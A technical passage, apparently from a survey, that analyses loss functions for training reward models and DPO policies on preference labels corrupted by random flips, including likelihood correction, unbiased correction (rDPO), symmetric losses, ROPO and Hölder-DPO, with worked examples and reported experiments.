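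They also showed how to estimate the matrix without clean labels, if each class has some "perfect examples" whose clean label is certain. If everyone would prefer A in some pair, any label for B must be a flip, so once a network has learned the recorded frequencies, the flip rate is one minus its most confident prediction. This method suits preferences poorly because Bradley–Terry never gives a choice a probability of exactly 1. If the clearest pair has a clean probability of 0.99 and the true flip rate is 0.2, its recorded frequency is 0.794 and the estimated flip rate is 0.206. The estimate is close, but using it in the loss pushes this pair's margin toward infinity. If the network has memorized its labels, the estimate is too low instead, because its most confident predictions approach 1 and the estimated flip rate approaches zero.

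### Tests with known flips

Luo and colleagues tested Copas's likelihood on simulated comparisons in which the true margin is a weighted sum of features, as in a linear reward model. They measured two kinds of error in the learned weights. The relative error is the distance between the learned and true weights divided by the size of the true weights, so it includes errors of scale. The angle error is only the difference in their direction.

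| Which labels they flipped | Relative error, logistic | Relative error, corrected | Angle error, logistic | Angle error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10–40% | 0.632 | 0.385 | 0.383 | 0.374 |
| 10–40%, tied to an irrelevant feature | 0.666 | 0.530 | 0.591 | 0.571 |
| 5–10%, only clear preferences | not given | not given | 0.150 | 0.093 |

With random flips, the correction removed more than a third of the relative error, nearly all of it by improving the scale of the learned weights rather than their direction. In theory, random flips shrink a linear model's weights without changing their direction if its features are spread evenly in all directions, so the correction only has to restore the scale. But when the flips affected only comparisons with a true margin of at least 3.5, the correction cut the angle error by 38%, bringing it close to the 0.078 that clean labels would have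 given. The ordinary loss gives these flipped labels nearly full weight.

Luo and colleagues tuned every method on clean validation data, which developers seldom have, so the correction may do worse in practice than these results suggest. It also increased the error in simulations where no labels were flipped. The corrected likelihood had a relative error of 0.311, compared with 0.162 for the ordinary loss.

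*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* tests forward correction on explicit reward models for language-model responses. The models are small networks that score single responses, not pairs, and are trained on the frozen internal representations of an existing reward model. The researchers reduced each dataset's ratings to binary labels, good or bad, then flipped 20% of the training labels and kept the test labels clean.

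| Dataset | Squared error, ordinary → corrected | Absolute error, ordinary → corrected | R², ordinary → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 → 0.080 | 0.258 → 0.205 | 0.087 → 0.116 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.120 → 0.117 | 0.315 → 0.267 | 0.395 → 0.409 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 → 0.083 | 0.273 → 0.113 | 0.642 → 0.668 |

Squared error fell by 3% to 7% and absolute error by 15% to 59%. The fall in absolute error is less informative, because absolute error can improve when predictions become more extreme, even if they are overconfident. Suppose 90% of responses of some kind are good. Raising the prediction from 0.74 to the correct 0.90 lowers the expected absolute error from 0.31 to 0.18. Raising it further to 1 lowers the absolute error to 0.10 but increases the squared error from 0.09 to 0.10. Expected squared error is lowest at the true probability, so its small decline is better evidence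 that the predictions became more accurate. The paper gives no error bars for these figures. On all three datasets, forward correction's squared error was at least as high as that of every other noise-handling method in the comparison.

The main mechanism also applies to comparisons. Flips pull predicted probabilities towards one half, and the correction moves them back away from it, whether the probability comes from a single score or from a margin. But part of the benefit may be specific to single responses. If only 10% of responses are good, flipping 20% of the labels raises the apparent share to 26%, and the correction also removes this error. The HelpSteer figures imply a split of about 90 to 10 between the two test labels. Comparisons have no such imbalance when the order of the two responses is arbitrary, and an error that raises every score equally cancels out of the margin. The imbalance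 cannot explain all of the benefit, though, because the largest gains were on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the labels are split almost evenly.

Neither of these tests shows what the correction does to a language-model policy. The reinforcement learning experiments in the optimal transport paper leave out the forward-corrected reward model, and Luo and colleagues' main comparison of DPO-trained language models leaves out Copas's likelihood.

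## Unbiased correction with a known flip rate

Likelihood correction changes the prediction before scoring it, and the resulting loss is no longer convex. Unbiased correction keeps the ordinary prediction and subtracts part of the loss on the reverse label, chosen so that the effect of random flips cancels on average.

### The loss and its average over flips

In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, constructed such a loss for binary classifiers. For comparisons with a single assumed rate α, it becomes

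L(z) = [(1 − α)ℓ(z) − αℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2α).

Let m be the margin in favor of the response that the clean label prefers. The recorded margin z equals m with probability 1 − ε and −m with probability ε. If α = ε, the average loss is

(1 − ε)L(m) + εL(−m) = [((1 − ε)² − ε²)ℓ(m) + (ε(1 − ε) − (1 − ε)ε)ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε) = ℓ(m).

The terms in ℓ(−m) cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε. If m is 2.20 and the flip rate is 0.2, a correct label has a loss of −0.63 and a flipped label has a loss of 3.03. Their average, weighted 80 to 20, is 0.11, the ordinary logistic loss on the clean label.

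Patrini and colleagues extended the construction to any number of classes with "backward correction", which multiplies the losses for all possible labels by the inverse of the matrix that forward correction uses. They note that the corrected loss can be negative, as it is for the correct label above.

Chowdhury and colleagues extended the loss to preference data, applying the same formula to DPO (as robust DPO, or rDPO) and to explicit reward models.

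With many labels for a pair, this loss and the likelihood-corrected loss have their minimum at the same margin, so this loss also recovers the clean margin in the running example. The two methods behave differently when there are few labels or when comparisons share parameters.

### Label smoothing with a negative rate

Substituting ℓ(−z) = z + ℓ(z) into the loss gives

L(z) = ℓ(z) − αz/(1 − 2α).

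Label smoothing adds α to the loss for each unit of margin in favor of the recorded winner. Unbiased correction subtracts α/(1 − 2α) for each unit, so it is label smoothing with a negative rate. At α = 0.2, that rate is −1/3, which is the rate needed to undo the flips in the running example.

In work on image classifiers, *To Smooth or Not?* (2021) proves the same identity, showing that backward correction is a special case of negative label smoothing when every class has the same flip rate. The theorem also includes forward correction as a special case. For comparisons, that can hold only for the position of the minimum, because the target in forward (likelihood) correction depends on the margin and no constant smoothing rate can reproduce it.

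Unbiased correction and likelihood correction differ greatly in how they weight labels that the model contradicts. The gradient weight of the unbiased loss is σ(−z) + α/(1 − 2α), where z is the margin. At α = 0.2 and a margin of −4, this weight is 1.32, compared with 0.05 for likelihood correction. At a margin of 4, the weights are 0.35 and 0.01. Unbiased correction does not identify flipped labels. It gives every label more weight than likelihood correction does, including the wrong ones, and relies on the correct labels to outnumber them.

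Flipped labels can still outweigh correct ones, as in the one-parameter example from the previous section, which has one flipped outlier and ten correct comparisons. The logistic loss gives a parameter of −0.05 there, although the true value is positive. The unbiased loss at α = 0.2 gives −0.11, which is even further from the true value, because its bonus depends on the total recorded margin and the flipped comparison dominates that total. Such errors would cancel only when averaged over many datasets with different flips.

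The unbiased logistic loss has no false minima because it is convex. The correction adds a linear term to the logistic loss, which leaves its curvature unchanged. Natarajan and colleagues prove that the corrected loss stays convex for any convex loss with the same second derivative at z and −z, including the logistic and squared losses. The hinge loss doesn't meet this condition, and its corrected version is generally not convex.

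With the squared loss, unbiased correction only changes the reward scale. IPO, a variant of DPO, trains with (z − ½)², where z is the same margin as in DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues propose correcting this loss too, and the corrected loss simplifies, apart from a constant, to z² − z/(1 − 2α). Its minimum for a single comparison moves from ½ to ½/(1 − 2α). Multiplying β by 1 − 2α in the uncorrected loss has the same effect on the optimal policy, whatever the data. With the logistic loss, correction does more than change the scale, because undoing the effect of flips requires stretching large margins more than small ones.

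Natarajan and colleagues also allow the two classes to have different flip rates, which could suit comparisons in which annotators lean towards the response shown first. Suppose annotators pick the second response 10% of the time when the first is better, and pick the first 30% of the time when the second is better. The bonus per unit of margin is then 0.17 for labels that favor the first response and 0.5 for labels that favor the second, which are more trustworthy.

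### The cost in comparisons

Chowdhury and colleagues calculate the variance of the loss before dividing it by 1 − 2ε. After the division, the variance that flips cause in the loss on one comparison is

ε(1 − ε)m² / (1 − 2ε)².

For a margin of 2.20, the corrected loss averages 0.11, but its standard deviation is 1.5 at a flip rate of 0.2 and 5.4 at 0.4.

The gradient has the same problem. Suppose every error-free annotator would choose A, the model already gives A a margin of 4, and 20 of 100 labels are flipped. The 80 correct labels push the margin up with a total weight of 28.1, and the 20 flipped ones push it down with 26.3. The net upward push of 1.8 equals the push from 100 clean labels. But if 22 or more labels are flipped, which happens about a third of the time at a 20% flip rate, the net push is downward.

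More comparisons reduce this noise. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude from their error bounds that rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean labels. For repeated labels on a single pair, that factor is right when the two responses are almost equally preferred, but too low when one is clearly preferred, because clean labels then hardly vary and flips add proportionally more noise.

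| Flip rate | Bonus per unit of margin | Comparisons needed for a close call | Comparisons needed at a clean probability of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 1.6 times as many | 2.6 times as many |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 6.3 times | 16 times |
| 0.4 | 2.00 | 25 times | 68 times |

### A loss with no minimum

The logistic loss keeps raising the margin of a memorized label, but its gradient weight shrinks towards zero. The gradient weight of the unbiased loss never falls below α/(1 − 2α). If each training step raises a pair's margin by a hundredth of its gradient weight, a margin that starts at zero reaches 4.6 after 10,000 steps under the logistic loss and 34.5 under the unbiased loss with α = 0.2. Under the unbiased loss, the margin then keeps rising at a constant speed while the loss falls towards minus infinity.

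The loss can fall without limit even if the model doesn't fit every label. If all rewards are multiplied by an ever larger constant, then at α = 0.2 each unit of margin eventually lowers the loss by 1/3 on comparisons the model orders as recorded and raises it by 4/3 on those it contradicts. The loss therefore falls without limit if the contradicted comparisons account for less than 20% of the total absolute margin. For other assumed flip rates, the threshold is α.

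In the running example, 26% of the labels contradict the correct order, so the loss has a minimum for a model that has learned that order and memorized nothing. If the model can memorize individual labels and gives them all margins of the same size, the minimum disappears once it has memorized 7 of every 26 labels for B, because only 19% of the labels then contradict the model. For preferences with a clean probability of 0.99, 20.6% of the labels contradict the correct order, so memorizing a small fraction of them is enough to remove the minimum.

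The proof of unbiasedness doesn't rule this out, because it holds the rewards fixed while averaging over flips. During training, the rewards come to depend on which labels were flipped, so the average loss on the training labels can be far below zero even though the average on fresh labels cannot be negative.

Experiments on classifiers fit this account. Natarajan and colleagues report more than 88% accuracy with 40% of labels corrupted, on synthetic data that is not linearly separable. Deep networks can separate almost any training set, and with them forward correction has done better than backward correction, both in Patrini and colleagues' experiments and, as *Skeptical Deep Learning with Distribution Correction* (2018) notes, in later work by another researcher. *SIGUA* (2018) attributes overfitting under backward correction to negative losses in flexible models.

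In DPO, nothing else in the objective stops the margin from growing, because the KL penalty enters only through β. At β = 0.1, a margin of 34.5 means the policy has changed the odds between two responses by a factor of e^345. An explicit reward model trained with the same loss would also give some responses extremely large rewards, though developers could rescale them.

### What the error bounds assume

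Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the policy's learned parameters is at most of order

(1/(γβ(1 − 2ε))) · √(d/n),

where d is the number of parameters, n is the number of comparisons and γ is the slope of σ at the largest margin the model can produce. The result applies to log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, up to a constant for each prompt. Two of its assumptions exclude runaway margins.

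The proof bounds the size of the parameters and features, and therefore of the margins. Without a bound, γ would be zero and the error limit infinite. Even with a bound, the error limit grows quickly with the largest margin, since 1/γ is 57 for a margin of 4 and about 22,000 for a margin of 10.

The proof also assumes feature coverage, which means that responses sampled from the reference model vary in every direction of the feature space. With many more comparisons than features, a model cannot adjust one pair's margin without affecting others, so it can memorize little. This is plausible for a linear reward on top of a frozen network, because the linear reward may have only a few thousand parameters. If developers train all seven billion parameters of a language model on 100,000 comparisons, √(d/n) is about 265 and the bound is useless. For neural policies, the theorem also contains an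 error term that does not vanish as the number of comparisons grows.

The guarantee therefore holds where memorization is impossible or limited. Language-model training usually doesn't meet this condition, so good results there would have to come from early stopping or some other limit on the margins.

### Keeping the margins finite

Early stopping is the simplest way to limit memorization. In a single pass over the data, the model has not yet trained on a label when it computes that label's gradient, so the gradient is still unbiased. This is no longer true in later passes. Chowdhury and colleagues found rDPO robust in movie-review experiments that used about 1.6 passes, which left little time to memorize the labels.

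A penalty on squared parameters guarantees a minimum, because a quadratic penalty eventually outgrows a linear bonus. The penalty's strength determines how large the memorized margins become. For a single label at α = 0.2, a penalty of 0.05z² stops the margin at about 3.6, while a penalty of 0.005z² lets it reach 33.

Penalties can also make a comparison of methods misleading. Luo and colleagues warn that a strong penalty shrinks every fit, so a method that inflates rewards may appear to beat training on clean labels only because it undoes the shrinkage. They therefore used a very weak penalty in their simulations.

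Another option is a floor on the loss. *SIGUA* describes a non-negative version of backward correction and a more aggressive version that reverses the gradient on examples whose loss has become negative. The floor's effect depends on whether it applies to single comparisons or to an average. At α = 0.2, the loss on one comparison turns negative at a margin of 0.97, so a floor of zero for each comparison would stop training well short of the true margin of 2.20. It would also remove the negative losses on correctly labeled comparisons, which are needed to offset the high losses on flipped ones.

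A floor on the average loss over a large batch avoids this problem and works like the bound on the training loss described for likelihood correction. The average unbiased loss on fresh labels estimates the clean logistic loss, so the floor should be the lowest value the clean loss can take, which is 0.33 in the running example.

### Labels randomized for privacy

Developers know the flip rate exactly when they flip the labels themselves. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) considers annotators who don't want to reveal their preferences. A program reverses each answer with a fixed probability before it leaves the annotator, so anyone who sees the recorded label can't be sure what the annotator chose.

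This technique is called randomized response. Its strength depends on a privacy budget b: changing the true answer can change the probability of any recorded label by a factor of at most e^b. A flip rate of 1/(1 + e^b) meets this limit. A budget of 1 gives a flip rate of 0.27 and multiplies the comparisons needed for a close call by 4.7. A budget of 0.5 gives a flip rate of 0.38 and a factor of 17, and a budget of 0.1 gives a flip rate of 0.475 and a factor of about 400.

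Their analysis covers an explicit reward model that is linear in fixed features and trained with the unbiased loss. It includes a lower bound on the error of any method that learns from labels with this level of privacy. If the features and parameters are bounded by constants, the lower bound and the error of the unbiased loss grow at the same rate as b shrinks. The large error caused by noisy labels is therefore mostly unavoidable, and a better loss could reduce it by at most a constant factor.

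They preferred the unbiased loss to likelihood correction because their proof for likelihood correction works only if b exceeds the largest margin the model can produce. If margins can reach 4, the flip rate has to be below 1.8%. The unbiased loss has the curvature of the ordinary logistic loss, so its guarantee covers every flip rate below one half. The restriction on likelihood correction is a limit of the proof, and the method still reduced the error in Luo and colleagues' simulations with flip rates of 10% to 40%.

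The team also ran simulations with 3, 5 or 10 reward features and 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, making one training pass over the data. As expected, randomized response gave larger errors than training on the true labels. It also did worse than having a trusted party collect the true labels and add random noise once, to the training objective. With a trusted party, the extra error from privacy shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

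Even here, the known rate covers only the deliberate flips. Correcting for it recovers the annotators' original answers, including any mistakes.

### Choosing the rate elsewhere

For ordinary preference data, developers have to choose α, usually by trying several values and comparing them on held-out data. Natarajan and colleagues tuned their rates by cross-validation. Chowdhury and colleagues trained policies on HH-RLHF with rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and accuracy on part of the test set was highest at 0.1.

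That choice shouldn't be read as an estimate of the flip rate, which other researchers have put as high as 39% for the same dataset. Accuracy can show whether a given α leads to overfitting, but it depends only on the sign of each margin, not on its size, which α most directly controls.

Measures that account for margin size can be misleading when the held-out labels are noisy too. In the running example, the ordinary logistic loss on recorded labels is 0.57 at the uncorrected margin of 1.05 and 0.68 at the true margin of 2.20, so selecting by this loss would favor no correction. Selecting by the unbiased loss would favor the highest rate on the list, because the lowest possible value of that loss falls as α rises, from 0.57 at α = 0 to 0.33 at 0.2 and 0.10 at 0.25.

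The corrected likelihood is a fairer criterion because it scores a prediction of the recorded labels. But in the running example, the model can predict the recorded frequency of 0.74 equally well with any α below 0.26 by adjusting the margin. The data can distinguish between these rates only if the model links different pairs and its assumptions about those links are right. A clean validation set would settle which rate to use, but few developers have one.

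### When the rate is wrong

If α differs from the flip rate, the average loss over flips becomes

ℓ(m) − (α − ε)m/(1 − 2α).

When α is too low, some label smoothing remains and the margins stay too small. When it is too high, the loss still favors larger margins after the effect of the flips has been removed. For example, if the labels have no flips, α is 0.1 and each pair has many labels, a preference of 0.60 becomes 0.625 and one of 0.80 becomes 0.875. Preferences of 0.90 or more get infinite margins. Likelihood correction has the same minimum for each pair taken separately, but its gradient shrinks as margins grow.

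Luo and colleagues measured the damage in simulations with a linear reward model and no flipped labels. The table gives the relative error, averaged over 12 settings with 100 runs each. Their own method, RW-DPO, estimates how reliable each comparison is.

| Method | Relative error with no flips |
|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic loss | 0.162 |
| RW-DPO | 0.178 |
| Label smoothing | 0.239 |
| Likelihood correction | 0.311 |
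| Unbiased correction (rDPO) | 0.445 |

Unbiased correction had nearly three times the error of the ordinary loss. Tuning on clean validation data would have favored a flip rate of zero if zero had been an option. Luo and colleagues attribute the extra error to methods that "assume a positive flip rate", so the candidate rates were presumably all above zero.

The unbounded bonus probably explains much of the gap between the two corrections. In a third of the settings, the true margins have a standard deviation of 2.5, and comparisons whose clean labels contradict the true rewards make up only about 9% of the total absolute margin. An assumed flip rate of 0.1 is above that threshold, so the unbiased loss would have no minimum and only the weak penalty on the parameters would keep the rewards finite.

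The correction helps when some labels are wrong. With 10% of the labels flipped, its relative error was 0.219, compared with 0.364 for the ordinary loss.

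## Symmetric and bounded losses that need no flip rate

Likelihood correction and unbiased correction both need a flip rate, which developers rarely know, and both can do harm when the assumed rate is too high. A symmetric loss doesn't need one, because random flips multiply its average by a constant and add another constant, which leaves the same rewards minimizing it at any flip rate.

### The symmetry condition

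A loss is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K for every margin z, where K is a constant. Let m again be the margin in favor of the response that the clean label prefers. At a flip rate of ε, the average loss is

(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m) = (1 − ε)ℓ(m) + ε(K − ℓ(m)) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(m) + εK.

Neither 1 − 2ε nor εK depends on the rewards, and 1 − 2ε is positive for any flip rate below one half. So if one reward function has a lower average loss than another on clean labels, its average loss is also lower on noisy labels. This is true even for a model too simple to fit every comparison.

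Applying unbiased correction to a symmetric loss gives (ℓ(z) − αK)/(1 − 2α), which is the same loss shifted and rescaled, so no correction is needed. The logistic loss isn't symmetric, because ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) grows with the margin, from 1.39 at zero to 4.04 at a margin of 4. Flips add ε times this sum to the average loss, which shrinks large margins.

These results come from work on classifiers. *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization* (Manwani and Sastry, 2011) showed that the 0–1 loss, which counts errors, tolerates random flips, but this loss is very hard to minimize. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2014) proved that symmetry is sufficient for this tolerance, which made it possible to use losses that gradient descent can minimize. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) proved a converse, that a loss must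 be symmetric if it is to rank all predictors, including randomized ones, in the same order with and without flips. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) extended the result to ranking, where the loss depends on the difference between two items' scores, as it does in a reward model.

### The sigmoid, ramp and unhinged losses

| Loss | Formula | Gradient weight at z = −4 | Gradient weight at z = 4 | Bounded | Convex |
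|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (not symmetric) | log(1 + exp(−z)) | 0.98 | 0.02 | no | yes |
| Sigmoid | σ(−z) | 0.02 | 0.02 | yes | no |
| Ramp | ½ − z/2, cut off at 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | no |
| Unhinged | 1 − z | 1 | 1 | no | yes |

The sigmoid loss is the probability the model assigns to the recorded loser being preferred. Its gradient weight, σ(z)σ(−z), peaks at 0.25 when the margin is zero and falls off equally on both sides. The ramp loss has a weight of ½ for margins between −1 and 1 and zero outside that range. The unhinged loss is linear in the margin, so it gives every comparison the same weight, whatever its margin.

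No useful loss can be symmetric, convex and bounded at once. If ℓ(z) is convex, so is ℓ(−z). Symmetry makes ℓ(−z) equal to K − ℓ(z), so −ℓ(z) must also be convex, which means ℓ must be a straight line. As van Rooyen and colleagues point out, the unhinged loss is therefore the only convex symmetric loss, up to scale and offset. It has no minimum unless something limits the rewards. Charoenphakdee and colleagues propose the barrier hinge loss as a compromise. It is convex and never negative, but symmetric only over a limited range of margins.

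Symmetry's guarantee holds on average over flips, so training on a particular dataset can still go wrong. In the earlier one-parameter example, with ten correct comparisons and one flipped outlier, the unhinged loss sends the parameter to minus infinity because the outlier outweighs the other ten by two to one. The sigmoid loss is lowest at large positive values, where the flipped comparison has almost no effect, but it also has a local minimum at −0.09. Training from zero ends there, much as it did with likelihood correction.

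For some simple models, though, a symmetric loss removes an error that more data would not. In 2010 Long and Servedio constructed datasets on which a linear classifier that minimizes the logistic loss, or another of the usual convex losses, does no better than guessing at any flip rate above zero. Their construction applies to classifiers without a constant term, which include linear reward models because any constant cancels out of the margin. Van Rooyen and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 800 examples from a dataset of this type, with 40% of the labels flipped. The classifier trained with the hinge loss, a convex loss that is zero above a margin of 1, misclassified 42% of the test examples, while the one trained with the unhinged loss misclassified none.

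They also showed that a strong penalty on squared parameters gives the usual convex losses nearly the same robustness. Such a penalty keeps all margins close to zero, where the logistic loss is almost a straight line. The choice of loss should therefore matter less when developers regularize the reward model heavily or stop training early.

### Order without strength

If a fraction q of many labels favors A, the average sigmoid loss is

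qσ(−m) + (1 − q)σ(m) = q − (2q − 1)σ(m),

where m is now the margin in favor of A. Whenever q exceeds one half, this falls as m grows and never reaches a minimum. A response that 51% of annotators prefer and one that 99% prefer both end up with an infinite lead. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that the problem is general: no symmetric loss allows the label probabilities to be recovered from the predictor that minimizes it.

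Training stops before the margins become infinite, but the margins it produces are a poor measure of preference strength. For example, suppose three preferences have clean probabilities of 0.60, 0.90 and 0.99, a flip rate of 0.2, and separate margins that start at zero. When the weakest preference reaches a margin of 1.0, the other two have margins of 2.5 and 2.8. The true margins are 0.4, 2.2 and 4.6. After that, all three keep growing but the gaps between them barely change, so their sizes depend largely on how long training lasts. Dividing the rewards by a constant afterwards can make the model less confident overall, but it can't restore the gap between the 0.90 and 0.99 preferences.

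### What keeping the order guarantees

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, argue that a policy does not need this lost information. They prove that no symmetric loss recovers reward magnitudes from comparisons, which follows from the result on probabilities. They also prove that any reward function that ranks responses correctly is enough for the policy to improve on the reference model.

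The second result holds because the best policy multiplies reference probabilities by exp(r/β). If the learned rewards r have the right order, better responses get larger multipliers. Probability can then only move from worse responses to better ones, so the average true reward rises. The argument covers both reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model and SymPO, the team's method for training the policy directly.

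Improving on the reference model is a low bar. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 10, 1 and 0, the reference model gives each a probability of one third, and β is 1. The reference model's average reward is 3.7, and a policy trained on the true rewards would average almost exactly 10. Learned rewards of 10, 9.9 and 0 have the right order, but they produce a policy that splits its probability almost evenly between the responses with true rewards of 10 and 1, for an average of 5.7. This policy meets the theorem's criterion for success, and so would one that barely improved on the reference model.

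The guarantee that training finds the right order assumes unlimited data, a loss minimized as far as possible, and a positive probability of comparing every pair of responses. Language models have far too many possible responses to meet the last condition. The earlier example, in which annotators compare A with C directly but B with C only through D, also violates it because nobody compares A with B. There the sigmoid loss pushes all the observed margins towards infinity, and the order of A and B depends on arbitrary details of training.

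When the assumptions do hold, the symmetric losses have an advantage over the logistic loss. A fully flexible classifier would get the order right with either, because flips never move a recorded frequency across one half. But even in the most flexible reward model, margins must add up, so the lead of B over C must equal the lead of B over D plus the lead of D over C. Flips distort large margins more than small ones, which is why the logistic loss ranked B well above A. Adding a few direct comparisons between A and B would not change that ranking much. With the sigmoid loss, any reward function with the correct order approaches the lowest possible loss as its scale grows, and no other order can. Even very rare comparisons of A with B would therefore be enough in principle to determine which is better, but in practice their gradient would be so small that training might never reach the correct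 order.

### Errors that lean one way

Unbiased correction can allow for annotators who lean towards the response shown first, but it needs a flip rate for each position. Nishimori and colleagues show that these one-sided errors reduce to ordinary random flips. Swapping the two responses in a pair reverses both the label and the sign of the reward difference, so the loss stays the same. Randomly swapping half the pairs would, on average, make half the labels favor the first position and make the flip rate the same in both directions. This rate is the average of the two original rates, weighted by how often each applies. With the earlier example's rates of 10% and 30%, it is 20% if each position holds the better response half the time. Nobody has to perform the swaps, because they don't affect the loss.

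The argument works when annotators favor a position, provided the original order was random. It fails when they favor a particular kind of response, as in the paper's own motivating example of an annotator who prefers GPT-4 to an older model regardless of quality. Suppose such annotators make no errors when GPT-4's response is better but get 40% of the other pairs wrong. Swapping the responses changes nothing, because the bias follows the response to its new position. The factor 1 − 2ε is 1 for the pairs GPT-4 should win and 0.2 for the pairs it should lose, so the pairs it should lose count for only a fifth as much. A reward model that can't fit every pair will tend to learn that GPT-4's style is better. If the annotators always choose GPT-4, every label on the pairs it should lose is wrong, and a reward model trained with a symmetric loss will learn the wrong order for them with great confidence.

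Earlier theorems allow flip rates to vary between examples only under a condition that preferences don't meet. Ghosh and colleagues require classes that a classifier could separate perfectly if the labels were clean, but the Bradley–Terry model always gives either answer some chance of being preferred. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) has a similar condition for flip rates that differ between classes. It calls this condition restrictive, but reports that symmetric losses did well in experiments that violated it.

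Nishimori and colleagues list pair-dependent label errors as a limitation, and expect more of them when two responses are similar. This pattern does fairly little harm to a symmetric loss. Pairs of similar responses count for less, and their order stays right as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped.

### A test on handwritten digits

The team tested the losses on explicit reward models with pairs of images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The true reward of an image was its digit, and the clean labels came from the Bradley–Terry model. The team trained a small convolutional network on 10,000 pairs for 100 passes and measured how often it picked the larger digit in 1,000 test pairs. The table gives the accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

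| Flip rate | Logistic | Hinge | Unhinged | Ramp | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8 | 89.4 | 77.7 | 92.2 | 91.2 |
| 10% | 80.8 | 81.2 | 76.9 | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| 20% | 73.9 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| 30% | 66.2 | 66.5 | 70.0 | 82.2 | 80.9 |
| 40% | 58.3 | 57.6 | 61.6 | 70.8 | 68.8 |

At a 40% flip rate, the logistic loss trails the ramp loss by 12.5 points and the sigmoid loss by 10.5. The standard deviation between runs is at most 1.6 points for each loss, so chance can't explain the gaps.

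Symmetry can't be the whole explanation either, because the unhinged loss is just as symmetric but does much worse than the other two, and it is the worst of all on clean labels. The likely reason is that the network's output could only range from −20 to 20. The unhinged loss is linear, so it is lowest when every image of a digit from 5 to 9 gets the highest possible score and every other image gets the lowest. Such a model correctly orders any pair with one high and one low digit, and ties on the rest. If half the ties count as correct, its accuracy is 78%, almost exactly what the team measured.

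The ramp and sigmoid losses probably help mainly by ignoring labels that contradict what the network has already learned. Accuracy with the logistic loss fell 16 points at a flip rate of 20%, whereas Wu's reward models lost hardly any accuracy when 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF were swapped. A hundred passes over 10,000 single labels give a network ample opportunity to memorize them, and the logistic loss puts its largest weights on the labels that still contradict the model. Even without flips, Bradley–Terry makes about 9% of the labels favor the smaller digit, which may be why the ramp and sigmoid losses still lead slightly.

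The comparison leaves out early stopping and all the corrections that use a flip rate, so it doesn't show that a symmetric loss is the best remedy for memorization. It also measures only the order of the rewards, which is all these losses are meant to preserve. SymPO did well in the team's language-model experiments too.

### Mixing in some logistic loss

A loss that ignores contradicted labels can also ignore correct labels that the model hasn't learned yet. At a margin of −4, the sigmoid loss gives both the same weight of 0.02. For comparisons, the sigmoid loss is the same as absolute error, the gap between the predicted probability and 1. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, found that absolute error can perform poorly with deep networks on difficult image datasets, and proposed a family of losses between absolute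 error and the ordinary loss.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, do something similar for policies trained directly on comparisons. Their loss is

L(z) = (4λ/(1 + λ)²) · (ℓ(z) + λσ(−z)),

where ℓ is the logistic loss and λ sets the share of the sigmoid loss. The factor in front makes the largest gradient weight equal to 1. With their usual setting, λ = 14, the weight is 0.31 at a margin of −4 and never falls below 0.25 for more strongly contradicted labels. The model can therefore still correct a confident mistake. They keep some of the logistic loss partly because it gives softer probabilities, which they think may protect minority views.

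The logistic part also gives the loss a minimum at a finite margin. These are the margins that each loss would learn from many labels at a flip rate of 0.2:

| Clean probability | True margin | Logistic | ROPO, λ = 14 | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 1.48 | infinite |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 3.32 | infinite |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 3.76 | infinite |

ROPO's loss keeps more information about preference strength than the sigmoid loss, but it exaggerates weak preferences, predicting 81% for a 60% preference. Multiplying the rewards by a constant would not fix this, because the margin for the strongest preference is already too small.

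The full method also filters out suspicious comparisons and generates new ones, but Liang and colleagues report one test of the loss alone. With a Mistral-7B policy, the loss lowered the win rate against a baseline system from 90.6% to 89.2% when they added no flips, and raised it from 82.7% to 86.3% when they altered 40% of the labels.

### Losses whose weight returns to zero

Statisticians call a method redescending if an outlier's influence falls back to zero as the outlier becomes more extreme. For preferences, this means that a flipped label has no effect once the model contradicts it strongly enough. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, prove that ordinary DPO, conservative DPO and robust DPO all lack this property. They propose Hölder-DPO, which has it. The loss is

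L(z) = −(1 + γ)σ(z)^γ + γσ(z)^(1+γ),

with γ = 2 by default. Their list of losses that fail omits the sigmoid loss and likelihood correction, which both redescend as well.

At its default setting of γ = 2, the new loss is −3σ(z)² + 2σ(z)³. It is symmetric because its values at z and −z always sum to −1. Its gradient weight is 6σ(z)²σ(−z)², which is 0.375 at a margin of zero and 0.002 at margins of −4 and 4. It is in effect a steeper sigmoid loss, so it also pushes the margin of every majority preference to infinity.

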